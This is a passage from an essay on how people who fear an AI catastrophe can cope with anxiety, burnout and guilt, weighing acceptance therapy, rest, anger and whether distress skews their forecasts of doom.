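Bloom's approach to emotion resembles acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people learn to let painful thoughts and feelings come without struggling against them, and to act according to their values anyway. This therapy appeals to people with a high p(doom) because it doesn't depend on their fear being false. Cognitive behavioural therapists often ask anxious clients to examine the evidence for their fears, but Greenberg points out on 80,000 Hours that this doesn't help somebody who has already studied the evidence on existential risk and concluded that things really are bad.

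The therapy has reasonable support from trials. A 2015 review by Jacqueline A-Tjak and colleagues combined 39 randomised trials with 1,821 patients, whose problems included anxiety, depression, addiction and physical illness. People who received the therapy did moderately better than the control groups, by 0.57 standard deviations. The therapy did not clearly beat established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. A small trial by Ann Rost and colleagues (2012) found that it improved mood and quality of life more than usual care did in women with late-stage ovarian cancer. These women had good reason to be frightened, so the trial is closer to Bloom's situation than most.

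No trial seems to have tested acceptance on people who fear an AI catastrophe. Most of Greenberg's respondents had no clinical disorder, so they had less room to improve than patients do. Acceptance could also do harm if it helped someone tolerate a bad job they should leave.

Some worriers may need a different treatment. Bloom warns that thoughts of doom can become an obsession, and recommends exposure therapy, in which people face what upsets them, in this case the painful feelings, without their usual rituals. A commenter suggests that someone who keeps rehearsing how doomed we are should practise the thought he is avoiding, by spending a few minutes in private arguing that p(doom) is close to zero. Neither writer offers evidence from trials that this works for fear of AI, but the commenter's suggestion makes sense because thinking about catastrophe can itself be the ritual, as it was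 for the mother in New Hampshire.

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* advises people who feel hopeless to keep trying different techniques, and says they will very likely find one that works. This claim is encouraging but almost impossible to disprove, because anyone who is still unhappy can be told to try another technique.

### Choosing work and pacing it

If people burn out when their efforts seem useless, they should look for work they believe can help. Bloom recalls Yudkowsky saying that most people can't work hard on a plan they think has less than a 70% chance of success. Someone with a p(doom) of 95% can't honestly give saving humanity a 70% chance, but she might give that chance to designing a safety test that one company adopts, or to training three good researchers. This is the same idea as working for "dignity", with a smaller and more definite target.

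Rodriguez does something similar in her imagination. She can't help if humanity is doomed whatever she does, or if there was never any danger, so she sets both possibilities aside and thinks about the one in which her work matters. Yudkowsky's objection to wishful planning doesn't apply to this as long as she uses it only to keep up her spirits and not to decide which plans to back.

Greenberg thinks that people who try to work as hard as they can all the time are also mistaken about how to get the most done. Olympic athletes don't train to their limits every day, because rest helps them improve. One commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* said that output falls quickly beyond 40 hours a week, and that people can exceed this limit for only about 12 weeks before it backfires. Another replied that this contradicted his experience, since he had done similar things for much longer. The first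 commenter also pointed out that two extra weeks of holiday wouldn't reduce total output if rest made the remaining 48 weeks about 4% more productive.

How much rest a researcher should take depends partly on how much time is left. Suppose that a researcher who carries on has a 40% chance of burning out almost at once and never returning, and that a year off would cut this to 10%. If she expects to have ten years in which her work can matter, carrying on gives her an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 years of useful work, and taking the year off gives her 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If she has only two years, carrying on gives her 1.2 years and resting gives her 0.9. With these invented figures, the year off leads to more useful work if she has more than three years. People who are sure that catastrophe is very near therefore have some reason to push themselves, but anyone less sure would be unwise to work as though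 it were.

### Is anger better than calm?

Much of this advice is meant to calm people, and a critic could say that calm people bring about little change. Nguyen's point about the climate scientist who has to hide her despair also applies, since people with a legitimate complaint may resent being told to manage their feelings.

Some evidence supports the critic. In "From anger to action", Samantha Stanley and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 5,000 Australians about their feelings on climate change. People who felt angrier took more part in activism and had better mental health, whereas those who felt more anxious or depressed about the climate had lower well-being. In experiments by Heather Lench and colleagues (2023), people who had been made angry did better than people in a neutral mood at some difficult tasks, such as hard anagrams.

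The Australian survey can't show that anger protects anyone, because people who are already energetic and well may find it easier to get angry. Lench's angry participants also cheated more in one of the experiments, which is worrying for a movement that needs governments to trust it. A campaigner who wants a company to stop training a system may still do better angry than calm, at least during a protest, but someone checking a proof that the system is safe probably won't.

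Greenberg asks people to imagine a dial that controls how strongly they feel an emotion, and to decide where to set it. Rodriguez said she would turn her fear down a long way, but not to zero. Greenberg is more critical of guilt, which he calls a "dirty fuel", a phrase he takes from Stephen Zerfas. Many people achieve a lot by being harsh with themselves, but it can make them miserable and burn them out. Because they fear that they would stop working without the guilt, he suggests first trying other motives, such as working with a friend, on small projects.

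### Does distress shape the forecast?

Bloom admits that depression can make a person's predictions gloomier. Valentine, who helped found an organisation that taught reasoning skills to people worried about AI, went much further in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, published in June 2025. He proposed that people on LessWrong should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 still felt basically the same.

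He compared their talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to keep rising in pitch but actually repeats. He suggested that some of them carry distress from early childhood, before they had words for it, and that it affects how they see the world. When they meet others like themselves, he thought, they confirm each other's horror without comforting anyone, so each has to describe the danger in darker terms. He also thought that two decades of frightening people into action had exhausted them and made some of them deceitful and contemptuous of outsiders. He wanted them to describe a future they would like as well as the one they fear.

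Valentine did not deny that AI is dangerous, and he conceded that his theory would be hard to disprove. One commenter asked why anyone should blame childhood trauma in particular, even if the forecasts were distorted. Other explanations are simpler. Greenberg notes that people enjoy having special knowledge on which the fate of the world depends. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested that pessimism can be an excuse to ignore overdue bills and dirty dishes, since such small things don't matter if the world is ending.

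Another commenter proposed some evidence. He thinks the date of AGI matters more to people's emotions than to their strategy, so if they discuss dates more than strategy warrants, emotion is probably driving the discussion. But dates also matter a great deal for practical decisions, such as whether to finish a degree or have a child.

If distress makes a forecaster double the odds she gives to catastrophe, then when she says 60% she should have said 43%, and when she says 10% she should have said about 5%. Both corrected figures are still alarming, even though the distortion is large. Comfort can distort forecasts too, and an engineer with a large salary from an AI company has a motive to halve the odds. We can find out who is right only by checking their arguments, whatever their state of mind.

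Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that most people he knew with short timelines expected the critical period to be around 2032 to 2037, so they would learn little from being alive in 2028. Suppose someone's p(doom) is 80%, with 20 percentage points before 2028 and 60 after. If she reaches 2028 safely, her estimate should fall only to 0.6/0.8 = 75%. If she had put 70 points before 2028 and 10 after, it should fall to 0.1/0.3 = 33%. Valentine's test is therefore a poor one for nearly everyone except people who expected doom by 2027.

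Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of rapid catastrophe, replied that he had believed in his short timeline when he wrote it. By the time of the discussion, he put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 50%, about a year later than his previous forecast. He said that it had been really nice, psychologically, to see the date move further away. If he had needed to believe in doom for emotional reasons, he would presumably have been slower to revise his forecast and less pleased about it.

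Between June 2025 and late 2026, OpenAI twice paused training after alarming incidents, and the head of Anthropic called for the industry to pace itself. Valentine expected things to seem ever more dire, so a darker mood on LessWrong would not be evidence against his view. But he also asked how to tell whether a danger is growing or only sounds as if it is. Companies interrupting their own training at considerable cost is better evidence of a growing danger than anything people write on a forum, though these events don't show that extinction is near.

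Several commenters asked why anyone should wait until 2028 to relax, as Valentine had suggested. One thought people should rest more now and work harder as the end approaches, and called the reverse "exactly the wrong policy". Valentine agreed, and said he had suggested 2028 because he hadn't thought resting sooner was a real option.
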